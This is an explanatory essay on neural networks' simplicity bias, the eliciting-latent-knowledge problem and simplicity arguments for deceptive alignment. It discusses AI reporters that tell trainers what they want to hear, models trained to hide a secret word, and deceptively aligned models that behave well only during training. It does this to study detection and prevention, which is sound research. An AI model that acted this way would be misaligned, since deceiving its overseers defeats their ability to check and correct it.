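To explain the results, Valle Pérez and colleagues used a bound that Dingle, Camargo and Louis had derived from algorithmic information theory:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

P(f) is the probability that random weights compute the function f, and K(f) is an estimate of its Kolmogorov complexity. The constants a and b depend on the network but not on the function. If a were 1 and b were 0, the probability would be at most 2^(−10), or 1/1,024, for a function with a complexity of 10 bits, and at most 2^(−100) for one with a complexity of 100 bits.

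Joar Skalse, a co-author of "Risks from Learned Optimization" who also worked with the Oxford group, introduced this research to alignment researchers in a post in December 2020. In the discussion he sketched why the bound holds. A code can give common functions short code words, as Morse code uses a single dot for the letter E. A function with probability 2^(−k) then gets a code word of about k bits. The function can be reconstructed from that code word and a description of the network and how its weights are drawn. K(f) is therefore at most about k plus the length of that description, so a common function can't be very complex. The bound is informative only if the network's design is much simpler to describe than the functions it computes.

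The argument doesn't work in reverse, because a simple function can still be extremely rare. One commenter noted that the bound would hold even for a network that could represent only linear functions. Skalse himself gave the example of a program that copies its input to its output. It is about as short as a program can be, yet a fully connected network has great trouble learning to copy binary numbers. If it trains only on odd numbers, it doesn't reliably copy even ones. Each output unit has its own weights, so learning to copy the first digit doesn't help with the last. Recognizing palindromes is hard for such a network for similar reasons.

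Running time creates a larger gap. A few lines of code can define a number so large that a network would have to be bigger than the universe to add it to its input. Skalse also agreed with a commenter that a network without loops may be unable to "see" algorithms that repeat one procedure many times.

Valle Pérez and colleagues also mention a statistical lower bound, which implies that functions found by random sampling usually have probabilities close to the upper bound. But random sampling hardly ever finds a rare function, simple or not, so the lower bound is not evidence that the simple functions missing from the sample are common.

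Solomonoff induction's error guarantee depends on a lower bound on probability, which the Oxford bound does not provide. The universal prior gives every computable sequence a probability of at least 2^(−K), which keeps total error below K × ln 2. By the same proof, a learner that starts from P(f) and updates by Bayes' rule has a limit of −ln P(f). Suppose that the correct function has a 20-bit program, but random weights produce it with probability 2^(−1000). Solomonoff induction's total error is then at most about 14, while the other learner's limit is about 693. A network could therefore have a strong bias against complex functions and still be very slow to learn some simple ones.

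The same gap affects arguments about dangerous networks. Even if the shortest program that fits the training data were deceptive, the bound wouldn't imply that many weight settings implement it.

### Does SGD find functions as often as random sampling does?

Engineers don't train networks by drawing random weights until a set fits the data, which would take far too long. In 2018 Valle Pérez and his co-authors had to assume that SGD samples more or less uniformly from the weight settings that fit the data. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) tested this assumption by comparing how often SGD ends at a particular function with how often the same function results from drawing random weights and keeping only the draws that fit all the training data. The second procedure is exactly Bayesian updating, with P(f) as the prior.

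In the main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units learned to tell odd from even handwritten digits. It trained on 10,000 images until it classified all of them correctly. The researchers then recorded how it labelled 100 other images, and counted two networks as having the same function if they gave all 100 images the same labels. There are 2^100 possible functions, or about 10^30, and only about one in 10^25 mislabels three or fewer images.

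They trained the network a million times from different random starts. Because direct sampling was impractical, they compared the results with a million samples from a Gaussian process, a mathematical model of an infinitely wide network with random weights. SGD mislabelled 1.88% of the test images on average and the Gaussian process 1.61%. The two methods had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Gaussian process samples. The same few dozen functions made up 90% of the total for both methods. A function's probabilities under the two methods were usually within a factor of ten of each other, whereas the average function has a probability of about 10^(−30).

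Mingard and colleagues got broadly similar results with pictures of clothing, film reviews and radar data, with other architectures, and with several variants of SGD. They concluded that SGD isn't the main source of the bias towards functions that do well on new data, because random sampling has nearly the same bias.

The 913 matches aren't independent pieces of evidence, however. The group also found that errors on different images were almost independent, so the probability of a function is roughly the product of the probabilities for the separate images. If two methods agree on how hard each of the 100 images is, they will also agree on most of the common functions. The agreement is still substantial, but it covers only a small set of images on an easy task.

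A commenter on Skalse's post thought that the graphs showed large discrepancies and complained that the study gave no statistical measure of fit. The commenter argued that the evidence showed a bias from the architecture but didn't rule out a contribution from SGD. After corresponding with Mingard and reading the full study, the commenter accepted that the great majority of the bias comes from the prior over weights. Someone else doubted that a Gaussian process is a good enough substitute for real networks. Several readers found the word "Bayesian" in the title of the group's popular summary, *Neural networks are fundamentally (almost) Bayesian*, more distracting than helpful. The experiments support the claim that SGD finds a function with a probability roughly proportional to its volume in parameter space. Skalse agreed that the wording could mislead people, and pointed out that for some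 starting points, such as all weights at zero, SGD won't behave like random sampling.

This result partly supports the idealized-inductor picture. It gives one sense in which training resembles Bayesian updating with a prior that favours simple functions. But that prior is limited to the functions that one architecture can express, and it weights each function by the volume of parameter space that produces it, which only partly tracks program length.

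### Weakening the bias on purpose

All the networks in the experiments up to 2020 were biased towards simple functions, so, as the group later acknowledged, some other property they shared might have been responsible for their good performance. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for a way to change the bias without changing the architecture. In networks whose units apply the tanh function, a smooth S-shaped curve, the bias weakens as the random starting weights become more spread out.

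They returned to functions of seven bits, using ten-layer networks. They trained each network on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested it on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training data perfectly. Networks whose starting weights had a standard deviation of 1 did well on the test inputs if the correct function was simple. Networks with a standard deviation of 8 did much worse on the same functions, although they also reached zero training error. Both kinds did badly on very complex functions. A learner that chose at random among all the functions that fit the training data did no better than chance.

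Even the worse networks strongly favoured simple functions, making the simplest about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. But this wasn't enough to offset the number of complex functions, since the number with complexity K grows as 2^K. If each function has a probability proportional to 2^(−K), the total probability is about the same at every level of complexity. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−0.9K), the total grows as 2^(0.1K), so functions with a complexity of 120 bits together get 1,024 times as much probability as those with a complexity of 20 bits. A network with this weaker bias tends to fit its training data with a needlessly complex function, and SGD couldn't correct this in these experiments.

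Mingard and colleagues also predicted how complex the trained networks' functions would be. They multiplied the prior probability of each level of complexity by the chance that a function at that level fits the training data. A function that is wrong on 10% of inputs has about a 0.1% chance (0.9^64) of fitting 64 random examples, so few moderately inaccurate functions fit even a small training set. The predictions matched the results of SGD well for several target functions and training set sizes. On photographs and handwritten digits, networks with more widely spread starting weights also did worse on new images, although the group couldn't do the full calculation for networks that large.

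The evidence that the simplicity bias helps networks generalize is better here than in the earlier correlations, because the researchers changed the bias and saw the performance change. The bias is also close, on average, to the 2^(−K) of the universal prior. But the total at each level of complexity could be constant even if a few functions at that level were common and many were rare, so this result doesn't establish the missing lower bound for every simple function. A table of 128 outputs also can't show how a network would treat a short program with a very long running time.

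*Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) noted a possible link to Solomonoff induction and left open whether it was "superficial or profound". The 2025 version of the paper mentions the link as an interesting direction for research.

### Double descent

Alignment researchers had already found another apparent sign of a simplicity bias in 2019. According to classical statistics, as a model gains adjustable numbers, its error on new data falls at first because it fits the training data better, then rises because it starts to fit the noise. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues found that the error can fall a second time if the model keeps growing after it fits the training data perfectly, a pattern known as double descent. *Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) reported it in modern networks that classified images with some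 wrong labels and in networks that translated text.

Fitting a curve through ten noisy points shows how this could happen. Only one polynomial with ten coefficients passes through all ten points, and it may swing wildly between them. With 1,000 coefficients, infinitely many polynomials fit, some of them gentle, so the result depends on which one the fitting method tends to select. OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, which summarises research by Nakkiran and his co-authors, gives a similar explanation for networks, that SGD's bias leads it to a good solution when many are available, though the researchers did not yet understand why.

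Hubinger argued in *Understanding "Deep Double Descent"* that double descent was strong evidence for implicit simplicity and speed priors in modern machine learning. He reasoned that a simplicity bias would favour mesa-optimizers, because optimizers are simple, compressed policies, and drew on arguments about malign universal priors and minimal circuits to suggest that it might favour deceptive ones. Two weeks later, in *Inductive biases stick around* (2019), he went further and claimed that larger networks with zero training error can be simpler than smaller ones, so simplicity would keep mattering as networks grew.

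Parameter count is a poor measure of simplicity in this setting. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018) reports that the network that did best on new data had about 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest one able to fit the training set. Hubinger suspected that larger networks would have lower Kolmogorov complexity if he could count only their "essential complexity" and not the noise in their weights, but he had no way to do that.

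Hubinger's inference also assumes that SGD prefers short programs, which double descent doesn't show. The better performance of larger networks shows only that the training method has a helpful preference among the solutions that fit. Hubinger made his conclusion about larger models conditional on SGD's biases being approximately a preference for simplicity. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, reasoned in the opposite direction. He was less confident that double descent is a general effect than that larger models are more complex, so he concluded that something strange was happening in double descent. He also expected powerful AI systems to have too few parameters to fit all their data perfectly, in which case the second descent wouldn't matter. He thought the case for mesa-optimizers shouldn't depend on it anyway, since human brains are in the same position and still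 plan.

Another reader pointed out that the effect disappears if engineers stop training once performance on held-out data stops improving, which he said they do in all realistic settings. Hubinger agreed about early stopping but still thought double descent helps explain why bigger models are better.

Double descent isn't clear evidence about SGD in particular, either. Belkin's group found it in decision trees, which don't use SGD, and Mingard and colleagues note that it also occurs in Gaussian processes. A commenter on Skalse's post had argued that SGD can't be exactly equivalent to random sampling because random sampling wouldn't produce double descent. Its appearance in Gaussian processes, which the Oxford group uses as a stand-in for random sampling, weakens that argument.

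### Short descriptions or slow variation

In reply to Hubinger, John Maxwell suggested dropping the word "simple", because in machine learning it can mean either a short description or smoothness. A square wave that jumps between two distant values has a very short description but isn't smooth. A line that wanders randomly in small steps changes slowly, but describing it exactly takes a long list of steps.

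A curve can be broken down into slow and fast waves, and a network trained by gradient descent usually fits the slow ones first. This tendency is called spectral bias or low-frequency bias. Because of it, a network may take a long time to learn a rapidly alternating pattern, even one that a programmer could write in one line of code.

The Boolean experiments don't separate the two meanings well. Valle Pérez and colleagues tried two measures based on how easily a function's output changes when its input changes slightly, and these also correlated with probability. A commenter on Skalse's post argued that smoothness is what matters in these results, and that it mainly helps a network fill in the gaps between its training examples. Skalse thought that Kolmogorov complexity was also relevant, though he agreed that a function can have a short program without being smooth. *Parsing Chris Mingard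 on Neural Networks* gives the example of a function that reports whether an image contains an even number of black pixels. A short program can compute it, but changing any one pixel reverses the answer, so the function is as far from smooth as possible.

A more technical objection was to the Oxford group's baseline, which counted all 2^128 functions as equally likely for an unbiased learner. A network receives its inputs as lists of numbers, so some inputs are closer together than others, and almost any method that uses closeness will look strongly biased towards simplicity by that standard. The commenter who raised this gave an example much like the single unit with positive weights, and saw nothing in it specific to neural networks. Skalse replied that if many different measures of complexity give the same result, the right measure for networks probably does too. The commenter answered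 that turning continuous inputs into bits discards the information about closeness that the right measure might need.

The difference between the two meanings matters a great deal for mesa-optimization. "Risks from Learned Optimization" argues that a search procedure can be shorter than a list of the answers it finds. If SGD prefers smooth functions, Maxwell saw no reason to expect it to discover search procedures. He granted that smooth functions might also be compressible, but this wouldn't imply that any of them are search procedures. He did expect description length to matter in the long run, because eliminating redundancy is so useful to an advanced AI.

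### What the architecture and the optimizer add

The architecture determines which functions are easy to express, so changing it can change the bias. For example, Mingard and his co-authors added max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch, to a network that classified images of clothing. This made the most accurate function they had found more probable, both in training and under random sampling. Skalse regarded much research on architectures as an attempt to let networks "see" more kinds of patterns, such as arithmetic relations.

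The optimizer also affects which functions training finds. In the 2020 experiments, different variants of SGD gave functions slightly but measurably different probabilities. So did different batch sizes, although changing the step size could compensate for this. A theoretical model of gradient descent on an infinitely wide network, with infinitely small steps, missed many fairly common functions, and the functions it found accounted for only 65.8% of the SGD runs. Mingard and colleagues suspected that the tiny steps were the cause, which would mean that step size affects which functions SGD finds.

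Real networks also learn features, meaning that their internal layers come to represent useful aspects of the data. The infinitely wide networks in the Oxford comparison can't do this. In the 2025 paper, Mingard and colleagues accept that SGD probably makes feature learning possible, and that feature learning helps explain why networks beat other methods on large datasets. They also think that much of the progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases the optimizer adds to the simplicity bias present before training. One of the first readers of Skalse's post had suggested that the more gradient descent a network undergoes, the less the result might resemble random search.

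## Eliciting latent knowledge and the problem of bad priors

The Oxford experiments measured which functions training favours. In three blog posts from mid-2020, Paul Christiano had asked whether people should accept such a preference. He argued that fitting a neural network to data implicitly uses a "wrong" prior that no thoughtful person would endorse, and that this could make advanced AI unsafe. The posts were a step towards the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which he and two colleagues set out in 2021. The problem is how to train an AI system to tell people what it knows when they can't check its answers.

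### A prior nobody would choose

*Learning the prior* (2020) starts from ordinary machine learning. An engineer has questions with known answers, such as forecasting questions from the last few years, and wants to answer new ones about the years ahead. Many networks would fit the known answers. Depending on how she trains, she might get the one with the smallest weights, the one that SGD finds most easily, or the one that performs best when random units are missing. Christiano calls this a "somewhat strange prior" because none of these criteria selects for anything close to what a person would believe after studying the same data.

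In a companion post, Christiano switched from SGD to the universal prior, which favors short programs, to keep things simple. He thought the same points held in practice because deep networks are also a very broad class of hypotheses. He claimed that a poor prior can contain a better one. A program can predict the data directly, or it can contain a reasoner that judges which hypotheses are plausible before predicting. For example, the reasoner can ignore hypotheses on which no decision depends, which is the anthropic update from his argument about malign hypotheses.

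Suppose the shortest direct program for some data has 1,000 bits. Another program uses 300 bits to specify a reasoner whose own prior gives the data a probability of 2^(−600). Encoding the data with that prior takes another 600 bits, so the indirect program totals 900 bits and gets 2^100 times as much weight. As in the earlier argument, the reasoner may have its own goals and predict well only while someone is checking. Even a reasoner that aims at good predictions may have learned a notion of "good" that fails on the questions people care about most. Christiano was unsure how serious either problem would be in practice.

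The argument is weakest where it moves from the universal prior to neural networks. Saving 100 bits matters only to a procedure that compares total description lengths, which SGD doesn't do.

The third post was about facts that nobody can check. A model that predicts what Alice will say may represent what she is thinking, but its trainers can test only the predictions about her words. If they also train it to describe her thoughts, it might learn to translate its representation into English, or it might learn to give whatever answer would please the trainers most. Christiano thought the second behavior could be much simpler to describe than the translation, at least for a model that already represents people well. It takes more computation, because the model computes what is true and then computes what to say. He doubted, though, that developers could switch from preferring simple models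 to preferring ones that need little computation without falling behind their competitors.

### Borrowing a prior from people

Christiano's remedy was to replace the network's prior with a human one. Let Z be a few pages of background assumptions, for example about how to extrapolate trends. People judge how plausible Z is. They also forecast the answer y to a question x on the assumption that Z is true, and a network f learns to imitate those forecasts. The training process then searches for the Z that maximizes

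log Prior(Z) + Σ log f(y | x, Z), over the old questions x and their answers y

Suppose one text scores −10 for plausibility and −100 for its fit to the old answers. Another fits better, at −80, but is less plausible, at −50. The totals are −110 and −130, so the first text is chosen. People then use it to forecast the answers to a random sample of the new questions, and the network forecasts the rest.

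A reader asked whether the strange prior comes back one step later, since a network still has to predict the human forecasts. Christiano replied that networks do fine when the training questions are a random sample of the questions they will face. Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, objected that a network that answers N questions in training and 10N afterwards could give a catastrophic answer with probability 1/(10N) each time. It would have about a 90% chance of getting through training without one, and about a 63% chance of giving at least one later. Christiano agreed that his method guarantees only average quality. He saw rare failures as a separate robustness problem, which researchers could work on only once they had a way to tell good answers from bad.

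The size of Z is a bigger difficulty. To compete with an ordinary network, Z has to contain everything useful the network would have learned from the data. Christiano at first imagined a library of books that AI assistants would search for people. He later wrote in the comments that Z would probably have to look much like the weights of a neural network, and that this might be "just a reframing of the original problem". Somebody would still have to understand the weights. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, which explains the method under its later name, describes it as more of a research proposal than an algorithm.

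### A diamond, a camera and two reporters

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) addressed the problem of understanding what a network has learned. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit Christiano had founded, published it. Mark Xu had written *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* the year before, and Ajeya Cotra worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the machinery. Its predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these actions keep the diamond safe, but others might let a thief swap it for a fake, or make the camera show a diamond that is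 no longer there.

To predict the video correctly after such tampering, the predictor must represent the tampering somehow. That representation is the latent knowledge in the paper's title. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" does not formally define knowledge and uses only cases that its authors consider beyond dispute. Engineers try to extract this latent knowledge by adding a second output, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train the reporter on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

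At least two reporters would answer all those training questions correctly. The direct translator converts the predictor's representation into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the points where the diamond is and answers "in the vault" or "in the robber's pack". The human simulator ignores most of that representation. It works out what a person who saw the predicted video and the actions would believe, and gives that as its answer. The two reporters disagree only when the tampering is too clever for people to notice, which is when an honest answer matters most.

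The training data can't distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator, so which one training produces depends on inductive bias, as with the network that seeks red things instead of doors. If people mislabel some scenes, the human simulator has an advantage because it reproduces their mistakes. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" sets this problem aside by assuming perfect labels.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" first looks for better training data. A person who operates the vault knows which tricks she used, so her labels would expose a reporter that imitates a less informed onlooker. But a reporter could imitate the best-informed person instead. If AI assistants taught that person more science, the reporter could imitate her again. Gradient descent might still discover regularities that people couldn't feasibly learn, and a thief, or the AI itself, could exploit one of them. The paper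 therefore looks for ways to penalize the human simulator for how it works rather than for its answers.

### Penalties on complexity, time and late information

The simplest proposal is to penalize complexity. The human simulator needs an entire model of how people think about the world, while the translator needs only definitions of the concepts in the question. If the human model takes a million bits and the translation takes 100,000, the penalty favours the translator. The counterexample is a bigger predictor. The human model stays the same size, but the translation gets longer as the predictor's concepts move further from ours. Once the translation passes a million bits, the penalty favours the simulator.

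Christiano and colleagues make this precise with the Game of Life. The people in their example see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 square, and they think in terms of objects that drift, flicker or stay still. The predictor models every cell. A translator must store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each kind of object, so it grows in proportion to the number of cells in the pattern. A simulator needs only the rules for how the objects behave, which grow more slowly, so it is simpler than the translator when the objects are large enough.

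A penalty on computation time looks more promising, since reasoning through a whole human model should take longer than looking up a fact the predictor has already worked out. Again, a large predictor can make the translator slower than the human model. If the predictor has 10^13 variables, the translator may need to consult a great many of them to answer even a simple question, while the human model stays small. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" treats this counterexample as less convincing, because a simulator that reasons as well as it can has no fixed running time and the translator can reuse the predictor's work. It leaves open whether a set of sufficiently hard questions would give the translator a lasting advantage.

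The next idea relies on the predictor computing the predicted video last. A translator can report a theft as soon as the predictor has computed that it happens, but a simulator needs the video, because some later clue, such as a rip in a fake screen, might reveal the theft to a human viewer. Engineers could therefore penalize the reporter for all the computation used to produce whatever it reads, as well as for its own.

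This penalty rewards any shortcut to an early answer, including a dishonest one. Suppose a robber first rigs the camera to show the diamond forever, and will steal it only if nobody can find out. At that point, the predictor has established that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether the robber will steal it. A reporter that stops when it finds an argument that the diamond is safe *or* that people will think so can answer "safe" immediately, while an honest reporter has to keep going.

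Other proposals had similar problems. A human simulator would work with almost any predictor that produces video, so engineers might penalize reporters that work with many predictors. But a bad reporter could store a description of the right predictor and give nonsense answers when attached to any other. If engineers also compared answers across many scenes, the reporter could simulate the comparison too. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding answers sensitive to the predictor's state. A reporter could satisfy this by using the state as a random seed to choose among the stories a person would find believable.

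### Where training becomes a choice of the cheapest reporter

The problem relies little on the idealized-inductor picture. It requires that some settings of the reporter's weights amount to human simulation and that the training data fail to distinguish them from translation. The treatment of penalties relies on the picture more, because Christiano and colleagues apply the search claim to reporters when they assume that, with perfect labels, training ends with whichever reporter has the lower penalty.

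This assumption is easier to defend than a claim about a network's natural bias, because engineers put the penalty into the loss and SGD does reduce it. But a reporter that has already become a translator will probably remain one if every gradual route to a simulator with a lower penalty passes through reporters that answer badly. The predictor's features also affect the route SGD takes. It may easily reach a translator if one of those features tracks the diamond's location, or a simulator if the predictor contains a detailed model of people. The authors discuss the second possibility but set it aside because they consider a simulator that builds its own model of people harder to rule out.

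They also measure complexity in two different ways. In their pseudocode, the penalty is the sum of the squared weights, which they concede in a footnote is probably not the most realistic choice. In the Game of Life argument, however, they count how much information each reporter has to store. A network with small weights needn't have a short description, so the counterexample might not hold for the penalty that engineers would use.

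Doubts about SGD also weaken the remedies. If training doesn't reliably find the cheapest reporter, then making the honest one cheapest won't guarantee honesty.

### Testing the worst-case defence

Christiano and colleagues would answer that they aren't forecasting what training typically does. Their method is a game in which a builder proposes a training strategy and a breaker describes a possible world where it produces a bad reporter. The strategy fails unless the builder can show that the scenario is implausible. For most of their examples, they assume that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables and the probabilities that link them. They admit that real networks are much messier, but see no reason why a sound strategy should fail just because a predictor is tidy.

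They give two reasons for such a strict standard. A method that works for human-level AI might break down soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to replace it. Testing an idea on paper also takes far less time than testing it in an experiment. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution is possible at perhaps 50%.

Judged by this standard, the objections about SGD are much weaker. They show only that SGD might find the translator, and the builder has to show that it will. But "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" doesn't apply the standard to everything. A reporter that answers correctly until 2022 and then says "banana" would also fit training data collected earlier. The report excludes such reporters because realistic regularization is expected to eliminate them, so which failures count already depends on a judgment about inductive bias. One reasonable reply is that the banana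 rule adds complexity for no benefit, while human simulation may reduce it. But that is a simplicity argument, and only evidence about real training could show whether SGD rules out the same reporters.

The defence also doesn't cover the authors' forecasts. They thought their best practical methods might plausibly work in straightforward cases but would "almost certainly break down" for large enough models that contain learned optimizers. A merely possible counterexample can't support that prediction.

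*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of the central difficulty without assuming that training picks the simplest program. No training strategy that uses feedback and depends only on the agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct, because an agent that simulates the evaluation can do just as well. In one of the paper's examples, an AI answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rain and wind. Nobody records sunshine, so the trainers can't directly reward correct answers about it.

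This supports the decision to look beyond better data. Like the game, though, the theorem is about certainty and doesn't estimate how often training would produce a simulator. It also doesn't rule out strategies that examine what happens inside the agent.

### Looking for knowledge inside trained models

The counterexamples assume that translation is long or slow. Researchers can check this in real language models with linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of a model's internal activations. If a probe can extract the truth, translation in that case is very simple.

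Mallen and Belrose ran an early test on what they called "quirky" models. As *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) describes, they trained these models to make systematic errors when, and only when, the prompt contained the name "Bob". They trained probes on prompts without Bob and applied them to prompts with Bob, where the probes could recover the correct answers that the models no longer gave. However, the models learned these errors in a late round of training, which may have left their existing knowledge in place and changed only how they used it. A network that learned to deceive from the start of training might be harder to probe.

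A probe trained on known answers could still learn to track what people believe. Burns and colleagues therefore proposed a method in 2022 that uses no labels. It makes two versions of each question, one answered "yes" and the other "no", and looks for a direction in the activations along which the two versions get confident, opposite scores. Truth has this property, but so do other features, and in 2023 Farquhar and colleagues showed that the method can instead pick out whether a statement agrees with the opinion of a character in the prompt.

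*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of methods, including ARC's starting point of training probes on easy questions and applying them to hard ones. In one experiment, a model had to choose which of two solutions to a school mathematics problem was correct. The researchers gave one solution, chosen at random, a conspicuous but irrelevant feature, such as extra punctuation or a character who agreed with it. Performance fell most for the most conspicuous features. In tests on statements by politicians and other public figures, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning even when the prompt asked about accuracy.

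No method did reliably well. ARC's practical advice had been to train many different reporters and to distrust an action if any of them reported tampering. Canavan and colleagues tried a related idea, combining several probes in the hope that at least one had found the truth, but this helped only partly. Their results confirm that different features can pass the same training test and that training often finds the wrong one. But the outcome in these experiments depended on how prominent a feature was in the model's activations. Prominence is a different measure from program length or running time, and ARC doesn't consider it in its counterexamples.

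Linear probes find directions that track truth in most of the tasks in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026). The experiments used models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and the probes may have picked up features that only correlate with truth, such as whether a statement is phrased positively or negatively.

A model's answers can also differ from what it represents simply because it fails to use the information. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) compares probes with ordinary prompts on analogy tasks. With open-source models, probes did much better than prompts on analogies of rhetorical form, but no better on analogies between stories. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus scored 0.90 and 0.91 on the rhetorical analogies with prompts alone. The open-source models apparently failed to use information they had about the rhetorical analogies, and nothing suggests that they were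 trying to tell people what they wanted to hear.

Some researchers have deliberately trained models to conceal things. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), a model had learned to keep a word secret. Asking for the word in another language didn't work, but when the researchers also wrote the beginning of the model's answer, it often revealed the word in that language. The training had suppressed the word in English but not its translations. The concealment was crude, and the researchers knew what they were looking for.

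More recent methods train something closer to ARC's reporter. Some train a separate model to describe another model's activations in words, while *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the same model, with direct access to its internal states. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a language model with evaluators of varying quality, telling it how good each one is, and then asks it when deployed to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. The model might then report what it knows, or it might report what a slightly better-informed person would believe, and the evaluators available during training may be unable to tell the difference.

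## Simplicity arguments for deceptive alignment, 2022 to 2023

The SmartVault's engineers can't tell an honest reporter from a pleasing one if both give the right answers in training. Deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training to serve some other goal, raises the same difficulty. In his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger (2022) argued that training would produce a deceptive model by default. In *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith (2023), who worked at Open Philanthropy, called the talk one of the few public assessments of the question. He went through the same arguments and was much less sure of the conclusion.

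### Three models with the same training record

Hubinger starts by assuming very thorough training. In an experiment with the video game CoinRun, the gold coin was always at the right-hand edge of the screen, and the agent learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. Trainers can fix this by moving the coin. Hubinger imagines that they keep fixing such mistakes until the model has to understand exactly what they want in order to do well, though it may still not care about what they want.

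He borrows an analogy from Buck Shlegeris, another alignment researcher, to describe the models that could pass such training. In the analogy, God wants people to follow the Bible, and three kinds of people do so perfectly. Jesus Christ follows it because he has the same values as God. Martin Luther studies it closely because he wants to do whatever it tells him. Blaise Pascal has other interests, but he follows it to stay out of hell.

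| Kind of model | Hubinger's example | Why it behaves well in training | What its objective has to specify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internally aligned | Christ | It has the training objective as its own | The whole training objective |
| Corrigibly aligned | Luther | It aims to find out what the trainers want and do it | Where in its knowledge of the world to find what the trainers want |
| Deceptively aligned | Pascal | It has another long-term goal and expects to lose its chance at it by misbehaving | Any long-term goal |

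More tests of the same kind won't distinguish these models, so which one training produces depends on inductive bias. Hubinger thought nobody understood the biases of training well enough to rely on a single analysis, so he made two. One assumes high path dependence, where similar training runs can end in very different models depending on the route SGD takes. The other assumes low path dependence, where they all end at much the same simple solution, whatever happened early on.

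He found some evidence for both high and low path dependence. Researchers who repeatedly fine-tuned the language model BERT on the same data got versions that sometimes did equally well on other tasks and sometimes differed completely. As evidence for low path dependence, he cited grokking, in which networks learning arithmetic may perform badly for a long time and then settle on the exact algorithm, and the Oxford group's finding that SGD and random sampling reach similar functions with similar frequency. He leaned slightly towards low path dependence and expected the truth to lie somewhere between the extremes.

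### If the order of learning matters

When path dependence is high, Hubinger compares the kinds of model by how many changes SGD must make to reach each one and how much each change improves performance, rather than by simplicity. Early in training, the model has only rough proxies for what its trainers want, such as a crude detector for gold coins.

For the model to become internally aligned, these proxies have to become perfect before it learns how its own training works. Hubinger thinks this is very unlikely because refining a decent proxy brings diminishing gains. SGD will therefore improve the model's knowledge of the world at the same time, and that knowledge will come to include facts about training.

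SGD has a shorter path to the corrigibly aligned model, because once the model knows what its trainers want, SGD can replace the proxies with a pointer to that knowledge. But the pointer also has to pick out the right thing in unusual cases. A duckling that follows the first thing it sees will usually follow its mother, but not if a person raised it. Correcting the pointer for all such cases may take SGD many steps.

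He argues that deceptive alignment takes only one simple change, in which SGD makes the model care about gold coins for ever instead of only during the current task. A model that understands training can then work out that it will get more coins in the end if, for now, it does what the trainers want. It immediately uses everything it knows about their wishes, which a model with a half-finished pointer to those wishes would not do. From then on, SGD puts little pressure on the goal to change, as "Risks from Learned Optimization" had already argued.

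This argument depends on SGD moving in small steps and on the size of the gain from each one, and doesn't require an idealized inductor. Its weak point is the assumption that making a goal long-term is a simple change. Robert Kirk, commenting on the published talk, pointed out that the model must first be able to plan over long periods. Some proxies also make no sense when extended in time, such as a habit of wrapping up when a task is nearly over. And if goals and knowledge use the same internal concepts, SGD might redirect a goal to the trainers' wishes as easily as it could make the goal long-term. Nobody had measured the length of any of these training paths, so the ranking rests on intuition about which changes are easy to make with SGD.

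### If training finds the simplest solution

Under low path dependence, Hubinger adopts nearly all of the idealized-inductor picture, in which training can reach any minimal-loss solution and selects among them by general properties of the algorithm. He considers two such properties: how much code it takes to write the algorithm and how much computation it takes to run it. He acknowledges that real inductive biases include other properties, but says these two are the ones he knows how to analyse.

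He begins by counting the ways to be each type. There is essentially one way to be a Christ, because the values have to match exactly. There are several ways to be a Luther, who could, for instance, point to any of several identical Bibles. There are a huge number of ways to be a Pascal, because a Pascal can care about anything in the long term.

Then he gives what he calls a slightly more concrete version of the argument. He divides a model into its knowledge of the world, a planning procedure, and an objective, and adds up the lengths of the three parts. Every model that passes the training needs about the same knowledge and planning ability, so the difference in length comes from the objective. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the full training objective takes 10,000 bits, the shortest adequate pointer takes 500, and the shortest long-term goal takes 50. If the trainers' wishes become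 more complicated, the first two numbers go up and the third doesn't change, so for a complicated enough training objective the deceptive model is the shortest. It has to know what the trainers want, but it can work that out each time it runs and hold the result in temporary values, which take up no room in the weights.

Hubinger judges the size of each class by its shortest member. This is a natural shortcut under the universal prior, because one short program can outweigh many long ones, but it can give the wrong answer. A class with a single 20-bit member has a weight of 2^(−20), while a class with 2^15 members of 30 bits each has a total weight of 2^(−15), which is 32 times as much. The shortcut is riskier for neural networks. If SGD resembles random sampling, the probability of each kind of model depends on how many parameter settings produce it, and the Oxford group's bound allows a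 function with a short description to be extremely rare.

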